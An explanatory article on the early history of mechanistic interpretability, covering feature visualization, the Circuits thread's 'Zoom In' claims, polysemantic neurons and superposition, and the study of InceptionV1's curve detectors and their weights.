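# The Circuits Thread and Toy Models of Superposition: How a Few Researchers Set the Concepts of Mechanistic Interpretability

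## Background: neural networks, feature visualization and interpretability before 2020

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation a trained neural network performs from its weights and activations. Much of its vocabulary comes from three bodies of work that a few researchers around Chris Olah published between 2020 and 2022. The first, the Circuits thread, is a series of short articles about a single image classifier that began in March 2020 in the online machine learning journal Distill. Its opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), made three claims about what networks contain. All six authors worked at the AI company OpenAI, and the whole thread names nine. By the end of 2021, Olah had moved to another AI company, Anthropic, where *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced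 a way to reverse-engineer small language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published in September 2022 by a group from Anthropic and Harvard, used very small networks to study how a layer can represent more properties of its input than it has numbers to store them in.

### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "Labrador retriever", through a long series of simple sums. Its basic unit is the neuron. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. In many networks it then applies a rule known as ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces any negative total with zero:

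activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A larger input raises the activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. Without ReLU, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. ReLU also sets many neurons' activations to zero most of the time. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed one neuron across a large set of photographs and found that its total before ReLU averaged about −200, so it fired (had an activation above zero) in just 11% of cases.

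Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The Circuits thread focuses on InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network described in *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015). It won the classification task of the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 classes. Engineers train the network by gradient descent, which means they run it on many labelled examples and, after each batch, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

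InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron, with the same weights, to every patch of the layer below. For example, a neuron might cover two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of +1 on the left one and −1 on the right one. On an evenly lit wall, the two weighted values cancel and the activation is zero. Where a bright area of value 9 meets a dark area of value 1 to its right, the total is 9 − 1 = 8. If the dark area is on the left, the total is −8, which ReLU turns into zero. Sliding the neuron over the whole picture gives a map of the edges that are bright on the left and dark on the right. Real neurons cover larger patches and take in many such maps at once.

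The activations of a convolutional layer form a three-dimensional block. Two dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, or detector, applied at that position. InceptionV1 applies each detector at many positions in an image, but the usual count of about 10,000 neurons includes each detector only once. In this literature, "a neuron" usually means the whole channel.

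Neurons in deeper layers respond to more complex features. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers. They found mostly edge and colour-contrast detectors at the bottom, then lines and tiny curves, then circles and triangles, and in the fifth layer object boundaries and crude detectors for very small heads.

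A layer can also be described geometrically. A layer with 500 neurons gives 500 numbers for each patch of an image, which specify a point in a 500-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a combination of neurons, such as two parts of one and one part of another, is a direction between the axes. All three bodies of work address whether meaning lies along the axes or along other directions.

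Language models such as GPT-3 use a different design, the transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then combines information from them in those proportions. The MLP layer processes each position separately, with neurons much like the ones described above. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so later layers can still use the output of earlier ones. At the end, an unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities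 for the next token. To produce text, the model picks a token, appends it and runs again.

### Feature visualization

The weights of a deep layer are hard to interpret on their own, because each connects to a neuron in the layer below whose role is also unknown. Researchers studying image classifiers got around this by computing the image that would most strongly activate a given neuron. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gave the fullest account of the method.

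Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise. Because the network is differentiable, one can calculate for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the activation of a chosen neuron. The procedure adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the calculation. The 2017 article used 2,560 such steps for most of its images. The same procedure can target a whole layer, a mix of two neurons, or the score for an output class.

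Without constraints, this method fails. The activation climbs, but the image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person and do not occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why, though they traced part of the problem to layers that skip over pixels as they shrink the image, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the calculated changes. The method therefore needs constraints that keep the image close to natural ones, and much of the research before 2017 proposed such constraints. Some researchers blurred the image at each step, which removes the noise but also discourages real edges. Others randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image between steps, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. The 2017 article moved its images by up to 16 pixels, turned them by up to five degrees and scaled them by up to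 5%. It also ran the search in a different coordinate system, in which colours and spatial frequencies no longer vary together, and this produced clearer pictures faster.

A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second, generative network can produce. The results look the most photographic but are the least trustworthy, because a viewer cannot tell which parts of the picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

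The last step is to compare the generated image with dataset examples, the real photographs that excite the neuron. A photograph contains many things, some of which only happen to appear alongside what the neuron detects. Many of the images that most excited the neuron in *Curve Detectors* were of clocks, and someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. An image generated from noise avoids this problem, since everything in it is there because it raised the activation, but it shows only what excites the neuron most. Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that a neuron could respond to something else entirely at weaker activations, and that there was no substitute for looking at photographs across the whole range.

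One example in the 2017 article uses visualizations and photographs together. The simple visualization of a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 contained eyes and downward-curving edges, as if the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then added a term to the search that rewards a set of images for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

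### From DeepDream to the activation atlas

The core idea of feature visualization dates from a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues. It became famous in June 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog. Starting from noise, they adjusted an image to raise a network's score for "banana" until it showed bananas. They found that the method worked only if neighbouring pixels were constrained to be correlated, as they are in natural images. The technique was useful, they argued, because it exposes what a network has wrongly learned. For example, the pictures for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm, perhaps because the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without one.

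They also fed in ordinary photographs and repeatedly amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to, so a cloud that looked faintly like a bird became a detailed bird. Two weeks later, the same three published example code in *DeepDream* (2015), and the images, full of dogs and pagodas, spread far beyond the field. Olah was an intern at Google at the time.

After the 2017 article, Distill articles used feature visualization as a tool for studying networks. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) labeled each patch of a photograph with visualizations of the neurons that fired there, such as a floppy-ear detector on a Labrador, ordered by how strongly they fired. Because even hundreds of channels are too many to take in, they also grouped neurons that fired together on a given image. They released their visualization code as a library,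 Lucid, with notebooks that Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) advertised as needing no setup, so that outsiders could easily repeat the work.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) went from visualizing single images to mapping a whole layer. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random patch of each. They then arranged these activations in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, divided the result into a grid, and drew a visualization of the average activation in each cell. They mapped combinations of neurons because a network rarely uses neurons in isolation, and compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, from which people learn less about English than from its words. The atlas was also useful for prediction, and it explained why pasting a baseball into a picture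 could change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

### The dispute over meaningful neurons

In the usual account of deep learning, each neuron combines features from the layer below into something more abstract, from edges up to faces and cars. By 2019, researchers disagreed about whether this was true. Several papers had reported neurons that seemed to represent recognizable things. Zhou and colleagues had described object detectors in networks that learned to classify scenes, and Radford and colleagues had described a neuron in a language model that tracked the sentiment of a review.

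*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, also summarized research that cast doubt on whether neurons represent meaningful features. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge showed that a model which treats an image as a bag of local patches does surprisingly well on ImageNet, suggesting that a classifier may not need to represent whole objects. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns people cannot perceive. Other work held that interpretable neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread them. Olah and his co-authors noted that many of these papers were more nuanced than their reputation, and that the press had embraced the strong versions.

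A dog detector and a texture detector that fires on almost every dog look the same in most tests, and part of the trouble was that the two sides had no agreed words for the difference. The neuron that turned out to respond to fur had at first seemed to respond to dogs' heads, so either side could have cited it as evidence, depending on when testing stopped.

Researchers were also unsure whether the neuron was the right thing to examine. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions in a layer's activation space seemed as meaningful as single neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions were often interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. They said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful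 ones existed. They also showed a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, were soon called polysemantic, and they make it harder to understand a network one neuron at a time. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later split some of them into purer parts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that did not exist in this form in 2019. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few out of many learned directions.

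Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also acknowledged that they chose GoogLeNet for their demonstrations because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and that they did not know why. A sceptic could fairly object that results from the most favourable network are weak evidence about others.

Saliency maps, the most common tool for explaining a classifier's decisions, could not settle any of this. A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the input image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the answer. If it highlights a dog's ear, the network may have an ear detector, or it may have a fur detector that responded to the ear. The map shows which part of the image mattered but not which feature the network detected there. Each map also covers only one output class and does not show the hidden layers, which the dispute was about.

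It was also uncertain whether the maps were right about the pixels. Most such methods estimate an input's influence by multiplying its value by the rate at which the output changes with it. This works when the output is a plain sum. But if an output appears only when a wheel and a window are both present, whichever is added second seems to deserve all the credit. By 2018 several papers had found popular methods unreliable. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues did not think this problem dominated in practice. They also noted an exception that proved important for later work, which is that the relation between neighbouring layers is close to linear, so the influence of one on the next is fairly clear.

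User studies, the standard test in human-computer interaction, failed for a different reason. They measure whether an explanation helps people, for instance to trust a model the right amount or to predict its next answer, but a helpful explanation can still be false about what happens inside the network. Researchers with a background in deep learning tended to want a numerical benchmark instead, but this also scores the method without showing whether what it reports is true. *Zoom In* quotes Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of generative adversarial networks, on the state of the field in 2019: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

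Olah and colleagues compared the state of interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described in fields without a paradigm, where people share neither objects of study nor standards of evidence. They took their own standard from biology, and wanted to study parts of the network small enough that an experiment could refute claims about them. Someone who understands how a few neurons work together should be able to predict what will change when the weights between them change.

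## March 2020: the three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah and his co-authors published *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020. The title refers to points in the history of science when a new instrument let researchers study the world in finer detail, as the microscope did for biology. Olah and his colleagues suggested that deep learning might have reached a similar, though more modest, point. They proposed to examine single neurons, and even single weights, and to spend thousands of hours tracing how they connect, whereas most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network.

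### Three speculative claims

They made three claims about neural networks:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions."
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits."
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

They called the last claim universality. They also claimed that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits.

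The essay's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which is a single number that the network computes, such as how strongly a patch of an image resembles a curve. Olah and colleagues mostly treated individual neurons as features, but the word "directions" also covers combinations of neurons.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. Between two single neurons, the edge is simply the weight that joins them. Between two combinations of neurons in neighbouring layers, it is

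n₁Wn₂ᵀ

where W is the matrix of weights from the lower layer to the upper one, and n₁ and n₂ list how much of each neuron the two features contain. Suppose, for example, that the lower layer has two neurons, that the first connects to an upper neuron with a weight of 2, and that the second connects to it with a weight of −1. A feature made of one part of each lower neuron then connects to the upper neuron with a weight of 2 − 1 = 1.

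In a convolutional network, each edge is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position of the two neurons. In many parts of InceptionV1, the signal passes through an intermediate step with fewer channels on its way from one layer to the next. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights into and out of this step and treated the product as a single set of weights. This ignores a ReLU in between, so the weights they displayed only approximate what the network computes.

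Olah and colleagues labelled all three claims speculative, and took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of an idea even if it might turn out false. They also acknowledged that other researchers had already suggested versions of the claims about features and universality.

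"Zoom In" presents its three claims both as descriptions of networks and as advice on how to study them, and the two need different tests. An experiment can show that a particular neuron does not detect dog heads. It is harder to test whether features are the "fundamental" unit, because the answer depends partly on whether research organized around features explains more than research organized around something else.

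### The dog-head circuit

The most detailed evidence for features came from curve detectors, which later articles in the thread tested at length. Many researchers were more sceptical that networks contain neurons for whole objects or large parts of them, such as a dog's head. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) used neuron 4b:409 (channel 409 of layer mixed4b) as a test case. The photographs that excite this neuron show dog heads, but photographs that excite a snout or fur detector would show them too. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which is evidence that the neuron detects dog heads.

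*Zoom In* then examined how a network builds such a detector. ImageNet includes around a hundred kinds of dog, so recognizing dogs helps a classifier trained on it, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues described a circuit that spans four layers and handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately.

Over three layers, the circuit keeps two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. At each step, the units in each pathway have negative weights to the opposite pathway, so evidence for one direction counts against the other. In the last step, a set of pose-invariant neurons takes positive input from both pathways and responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

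To illustrate the mutual inhibition with invented numbers, suppose a photograph gives the left-facing unit a total of 6 and the right-facing unit a total of 2, and each unit subtracts the other's total from its own. The left-facing unit ends up at 6 − 2 = 4. The right-facing unit gets 2 − 6 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0. A neuron that adds the two outputs has an activation of 4, as it would for the mirror image of the photograph. If the evidence for both directions were equally strong, the totals would cancel and the neuron's activation would be 0. Olah and colleagues noted that the circuit therefore has some properties of an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

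The position of each part also matters. Units that respond to a head with a neck have positive weights only where the head should be, on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the weights from the two pathways extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs end up at the same point.

This surprised the researchers because the network could have used a much cruder method, responding to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, as models that treat an image as a bag of patches do. The circuit suggests that at least some of the network's dog detectors depend on how the parts are arranged. Olah and colleagues also mentioned more direct connections, through which parts of a head influence the later detectors without passing through the left and right pathways.

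The researchers planned a full article on the dog-head circuit that would test their account by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles Distill lists in the thread is about dog heads. Olah did report one such test in his 2020 talk. When the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is good evidence that later layers use the detector to recognize right-facing animals, as the researchers had claimed. It does not test the mutual inhibition or the final union, which are the more interesting parts of their account.

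Olah and colleagues called the general pattern "unioning over cases" and offered it as an example of a circuit motif, an abstract pattern that recurs in many circuits. The term comes from systems biology, where researchers look for recurring patterns in networks such as those that regulate genes. Cammarata introduced the team to this connection. Goh had found the first motif, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialized. *Zoom In* lists two other motifs besides the union: equivariance, in which a network has many rotated or otherwise transformed copies of the same feature, and superposition, which the car example below illustrates.

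The researchers hoped that understanding a motif once would let them understand every circuit that contained it. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that unions had not helped much in this way, but that equivariance had simplified the curve circuits about fiftyfold. Finding motifs still depended on people noticing them. Biologists can search for motifs systematically because the graphs they study are sparse. In his 2020 talk, Olah listed as an open question whether anything comparable would work for neural networks.

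### Polysemantic neurons and the car detector

Unlike dog-head detectors, many neurons are not easy to describe in a few words. *Zoom In* used unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 as its example, a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization gave no sign that the neuron detects some subtle property these things share, such as a shape. The generated images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things.

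Olah and colleagues considered polysemantic neurons like this one a major obstacle to studying circuits. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another neuron with five unrelated meanings, there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings but only one weight. The network may need that weight to be positive because cat faces in the lower neuron are evidence for cats in the upper one. But the same weight also makes car fronts count as evidence for cats, and its value doesn't show which of the 25 pairs matter. The ambiguity grows with every layer, so a chain of three such neurons has 125 possible readings.

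The researchers could still list what a polysemantic neuron responds to and, to some extent, reason about its circuits. As a better solution, they hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one in which every neuron has a single meaning, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons in the first place. In 2020 they had no working method for either. Olah said in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers, but he did not know how common polysemantic neurons were. He also asked whether some features might go unseen because each is only ever a small part of many neurons.

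A circuit for detecting cars suggested why polysemantic neurons exist. The layer mixed4c, in the middle of InceptionV1, contains a neuron that responds to cars and apparently nothing else. Its weights are easy to interpret. Wheel detectors in the layer below excite it when they fire at the bottom of its field of view, and window detectors do so when they fire at the top.

Olah and colleagues found that the car neuron's output went to a number of neurons in the next layer that mainly detect other things, dogs in particular, rather than to another car detector. They called this superposition, the first use of the term in the group's published work. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it combined them, so these polysemantic neurons don't simply reflect a failure to tell the two apart.

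They suggested that this saves neurons, since the network does not need a separate one for cars. A photograph rarely shows a car and a dog in the same place, so neurons that mostly detect dogs have spare capacity when there is a car. As long as the two do not appear together, later layers can still recover each feature accurately from the pattern across the shared neurons. Large layers make this easier, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit in a space of n dimensions grows exponentially with n, while only n directions can all be exactly perpendicular to one another.

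Olah and colleagues wrote that polysemantic neurons were therefore "in some sense, deliberate". A network has no intentions, so a more defensible claim is that sharing neurons probably lowers the error that training minimizes. The car circuit makes this plausible, but it is one example, and the essay did not measure how often neurons were shared or whether sharing improved the network's accuracy. A quantitative theory came only in September 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with experiments on very small networks.

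The example also weakens the case for studying networks neuron by neuron, the thread's main method. If a feature can be spread thinly over many neurons, a complete list of what each neuron does may leave it out. The example is consistent with the claim that features are directions, but that claim is much less useful without a way to find the right directions, which the team did not have.

### The case for a natural science

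Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability researchers, unlike biologists, rarely tested whether their results were true, because it is hard to say anything reliably true about how an entire network behaves, or even to decide which statements are worth testing.

This was their reason for making claims about only a few neurons at a time. Claims about the smallest circuits can be checked with mathematics alone. For larger circuits, researchers could test a claim by editing the weights. For example, if the right-facing pathway in the dog-head circuit inhibits the left-facing one, setting the negative weights between them to zero should make the left-facing detectors fire more strongly at dogs that face right, and the account is wrong if it does not.

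Each result, however, covers very little. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about its circuits, which would then be an "epistemic foundation" for interpretability. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah compared circuits to axioms, because people could in principle reduce any claim to them without having to discuss everything in those terms. In 2020, nobody had done this for the overall behaviour of a large network. Olah said in his talk that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged the field to understand a single one completely.

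Editing a weight can show that one neuron influences another as predicted, but the explanation still depends on the neurons being labeled correctly. If the "dog head" neuron actually responded to a texture found on dog heads, many edits would have the same result. Tests of circuits and tests of features therefore have to support each other. In its most demanding test, reported in *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team combined the two by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. The network's neurons responded to curves much as those of InceptionV1 do.

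### Reception and objections

Several early readers were enthusiastic. Evan Hubinger recommended the essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems safe, and connected it to Olah's view that machine learning should be more like the natural sciences. *Distill: Zoom in on Circuits*, published by Dynamically Typed, found the evidence for features and circuits substantive. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized the three claims in his Alignment Newsletter. The project also ran an open channel on Distill's Slack workspace, which had more than 300 members by the time of Olah's 2020 talk. Only about 20 of them were active, and about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits.

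Olah and colleagues sensed that many people in machine learning thought interpretability was too qualitative to be scientific. Their own evidence was mostly pictures, such as generated images and coloured grids of weights, with few of the graphs and accuracy scores that fill most machine learning papers. They replied that the discovery of cells had been qualitative too. They wrote that microscopes had existed for about fifty years without much scientific use until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a collection of drawings that included the first picture of a cell.

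The comparison shows that qualitative work can be important, but not that any particular piece of it is correct. "Zoom In" modeled its claims on those of Schwann, who observed cells carefully but was wrong about how they form.

Olah later gave better arguments. In the 2021 interview he pointed to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same averages and spreads but look completely different when plotted. Reducing a network to one number can hide almost everything of interest, especially when nobody yet knows what the number should measure. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn added a criterion for trusting a qualitative result, which they called the "signal of structure". They argued that some patterns, such as the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors, are too intricate to be noise or a product of the measuring tool. This rules out chance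 but doesn't establish what the pattern means, and they conceded that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

A group at Facebook raised a more specific objection in October 2020. It cautioned against treating the properties of single neurons as the key to understanding networks, and urged researchers to study how large groups of neurons work together (Meta AI, 2020). A position paper from the same month, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), argued that the field relied too heavily on intuitions from individual examples, including the apparent meanings of single neurons, and that in some cases this had already produced illusory progress. In a talk with the same title, Morcos (2021) included the images from *Feature Visualization* among those that researchers use to build intuition, and treated the focus on easily interpreted neurons as a case study in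 how the field goes wrong.

Both sides wanted falsifiable claims, so their disagreement was narrower than it looks. The Facebook results concerned class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron responds to one output class, such as Labradors, more than to others. If a network works well without class-selective neurons, that is evidence that it doesn't need a neuron for each class. This has little bearing on curve detectors, which are useful for many classes and selective for none. The criticism applies more strongly to the choice of neurons to study. Researchers who begin with the neurons that are easiest to interpret can test each one rigorously and still have a misleading picture of the network. The car circuit gave Olah and colleagues their own reason to worry about this.

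Olah himself called the difficulty of scaling the main downside of circuits. In 2021 he estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. He was still optimistic because features in larger models often seemed crisper and easier to understand, and motifs could simplify a circuit many times over. He also thought that researchers might find larger structures, comparable to tissues in the body, and then need to study only the safety-relevant parts in detail. He thought a thousand people could audit a model by hand if the stakes were high enough. He was less keen on automating the analysis with AI, partly because he liked the idea of humans doing the understanding and partly because automation would combine several immature ideas. No one had shown that any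 of these proposals worked at the scale of a language model.

Universality had the weakest evidence of the three claims, and "Zoom In" called that evidence anecdotal. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a boundary between fine texture and a smooth area, had appeared in several image classifiers with different designs, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Earlier research had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but this didn't prove that the neurons detected the same feature, since a fur detector and a dog detector would also be correlated. Olah and colleagues said that a proper test would have to show that the same features form in many models, and then that the same weights connect them. They had not done this, and were unsure whether the low-level features they had seen were typical or exceptional.

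*Zoom In* argued that the study of circuits would survive if universality proved false, but as a different kind of project. If the same features form in every model, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it for each new model. If not, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these did not change every year. Later articles in the thread compared more vision models, and research on language models has since made the universality claim more precise. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code and found that circuits form for largely the same concepts in both, but that the layers that process those concepts and the way the circuits build up are different.

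## 2020 to 2021: reading algorithms off the weights of a vision model

Through the rest of 2020 and into 2021, the team tested its claims about features and circuits on InceptionV1. Its most thorough tests were on a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer, that respond to curves. The team planned three articles about them. *Curve Detectors* covers what the neurons respond to, and *Curve Circuits*, published on 30 January 2021, covers the weights that produce this behaviour. The third was to compare curve detectors in different models, but Distill lists no such article in the thread.

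Cammarata and his co-authors chose curves because they are a borderline case in the dispute over whether neurons detect meaningful features. Most researchers accepted that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters, which detect edges at a particular angle, and a curve detector is only slightly more complex. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that a person can trace every path back to the pixels. Still, finding curves in natural photographs is hard, and arguably an unsolved problem in classical computer vision. InceptionV1's training rewarded it only for naming the right ImageNet class, not directly for detecting curves.

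Each of the ten neurons responds most to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and less as the curve turns away from it. Cammarata and his co-authors thought that people often disagreed about such neurons because "this neuron detects curves" can mean several things, so they distinguished four claims. Causality means that the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to appear with it. Generality means that it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that it has no second, unrelated function. Family means that the neurons together cover every orientation.

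In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had listed seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and noted that the same arguments could be used to test any other feature. Four concern the neurons' responses to images and three the weights.

### What the neurons respond to

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the search also favored images that differed from one another. This shows that curves make the neuron fire, and makes it unlikely that something unrelated excites it about as strongly. Because the method searches for the strongest response, it provides little evidence about weak activations.

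The generated images also had odd small lines at right angles to the curve, which the team called combing. The researchers considered several explanations but did not settle on one. One was that many curves in the modern world, such as wheels and clock faces, have such lines. Another was that the lines were a side effect of a shortcut in the circuit.

To study weaker activations, the team used photographs and focused on one neuron, 3b:379 (channel 379 of mixed3b). The images that activated it most contained curves like the one in its visualization. Images with weak positive activations had curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Straight lines gave values near zero before ReLU, and the most negative values came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

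Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His labels separated cleanly by activation. But activations become exponentially less frequent as they get stronger, so strong ones are very rare. Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated the neuron weakly. Most of the images he would label as curves even appeared to fall in the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, which the team attributed partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

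The team argued that counting images gives too much weight to small activations that hardly affect later layers. They proposed multiplying each activation by how often it occurs, which gives its contribution to the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one image in 20 and of 500 on one image in 1,000. The weak activations are fifty times as common, but they add only 5 × 1/20 = 0.25 to the average, while the strong ones add 500 × 1/1,000 = 0.5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

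That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves of the right orientation. The team attributed this to Cammarata missing faint curves, partly because staring at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages. To check, the researchers visualized what had driven the neuron in each image by multiplying the activations in the layer below by the neuron's weights. Many of these pictures showed subtle curves, and the team called 3b:379 superhuman in such cases. The check is not fully independent, because the neuron's largest weights come from detectors of lines and smaller curves, so a picture built from its weighted inputs will tend to contain curve fragments whatever the photograph shows. Of the four claims, purity has the weakest support from the photographs.

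Drawn curves avoid the problem of labels because the researcher sets the orientation and radius exactly. The team rendered thousands of combinations and found that simple line drawings could excite the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. Colour and fill made little difference. These results rule out clocks, wheels and other objects that happen to contain curves as the real target. To check that the neurons were not responding to just any shape at the right angle, the team also drew sharp angles and rounded them off step by step. The activation rose at each step, as expected if the neurons prefer curves. Within a narrow band of orientations, the neurons also responded partially to straight edges, which the team treated as curves of infinite radius.

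Although the neurons detect curves reliably on ordinary images, the drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature barely visible to a person could move their activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and his co-authors called the neurons fragile and expected that an attacker who could alter every pixel would find worse cases. They saw similar fragility as early as the network's second layer.

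In the fourth test, the team checked whether the neurons formed a family. They took photographs that excited one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded all the detectors at once. As one neuron's activation fell, its neighbour's rose, and each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred angle. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated copies of the same thing, though it does not show what that thing is. When the team measured the family's coverage with drawn curves, they found two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. They pointed to other neurons in the layer, which they called double curve detectors, that respond to two quite different orientations and partly fill the gaps.

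### How the weights build a curve

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers. In the third layer, some neurons respond to several small curves nested inside one another. The curve detectors in the fourth layer, mixed3a, resemble those in the fifth, mixed3b, but also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The team called these weak responses echoes. By the sixth layer, mixed4a, curves have begun to merge with objects. Photographs showed that one neuron there, which had looked like a curve detector with confusing extra responses, detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

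The main inputs to a curve detector in mixed3b are line detectors and the smaller curve detectors in mixed3a. A five by five grid of weights connects each early curve detector to a later one. When both are tuned to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc with the shape of the later neuron's curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or near zero. The later neuron therefore responds to small curves that run along the tangent at each point of a larger one. If the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the early detector's orientation better matches the curve. When the early detector is tuned to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

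Suppose, with invented numbers, that five positions in the grid lie on the arc, each with a weight of 2, and that the later neuron has a bias of −10. A full curve of the right orientation gives the early detector an activation of 3 at all five positions, so the total is 5 × 3 × 2 − 10 = 20, and the neuron fires. A short fragment that reaches only one position gives 3 × 2 − 10 = −4, which ReLU turns into zero. A curve facing the opposite way excites the opposing early detectors, whose weights are −2, and the total is −30 − 10 = −40.

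In the photographs and drawings, the strongest negative totals come from curves with the wrong orientation because such curves inhibit the neuron. The same inhibition probably helps explain why the echoes in mixed3a have disappeared in mixed3b.

Olah and colleagues treated the structure of the weights as a fifth argument that the neurons detect curves. The weights also give a kind of evidence that photographs cannot about whether the neurons detect only curves, because a second function would need weights to support it. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested one, but they acknowledged many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. A rare second function could depend on these weights and go unnoticed, particularly if it used many of them together.

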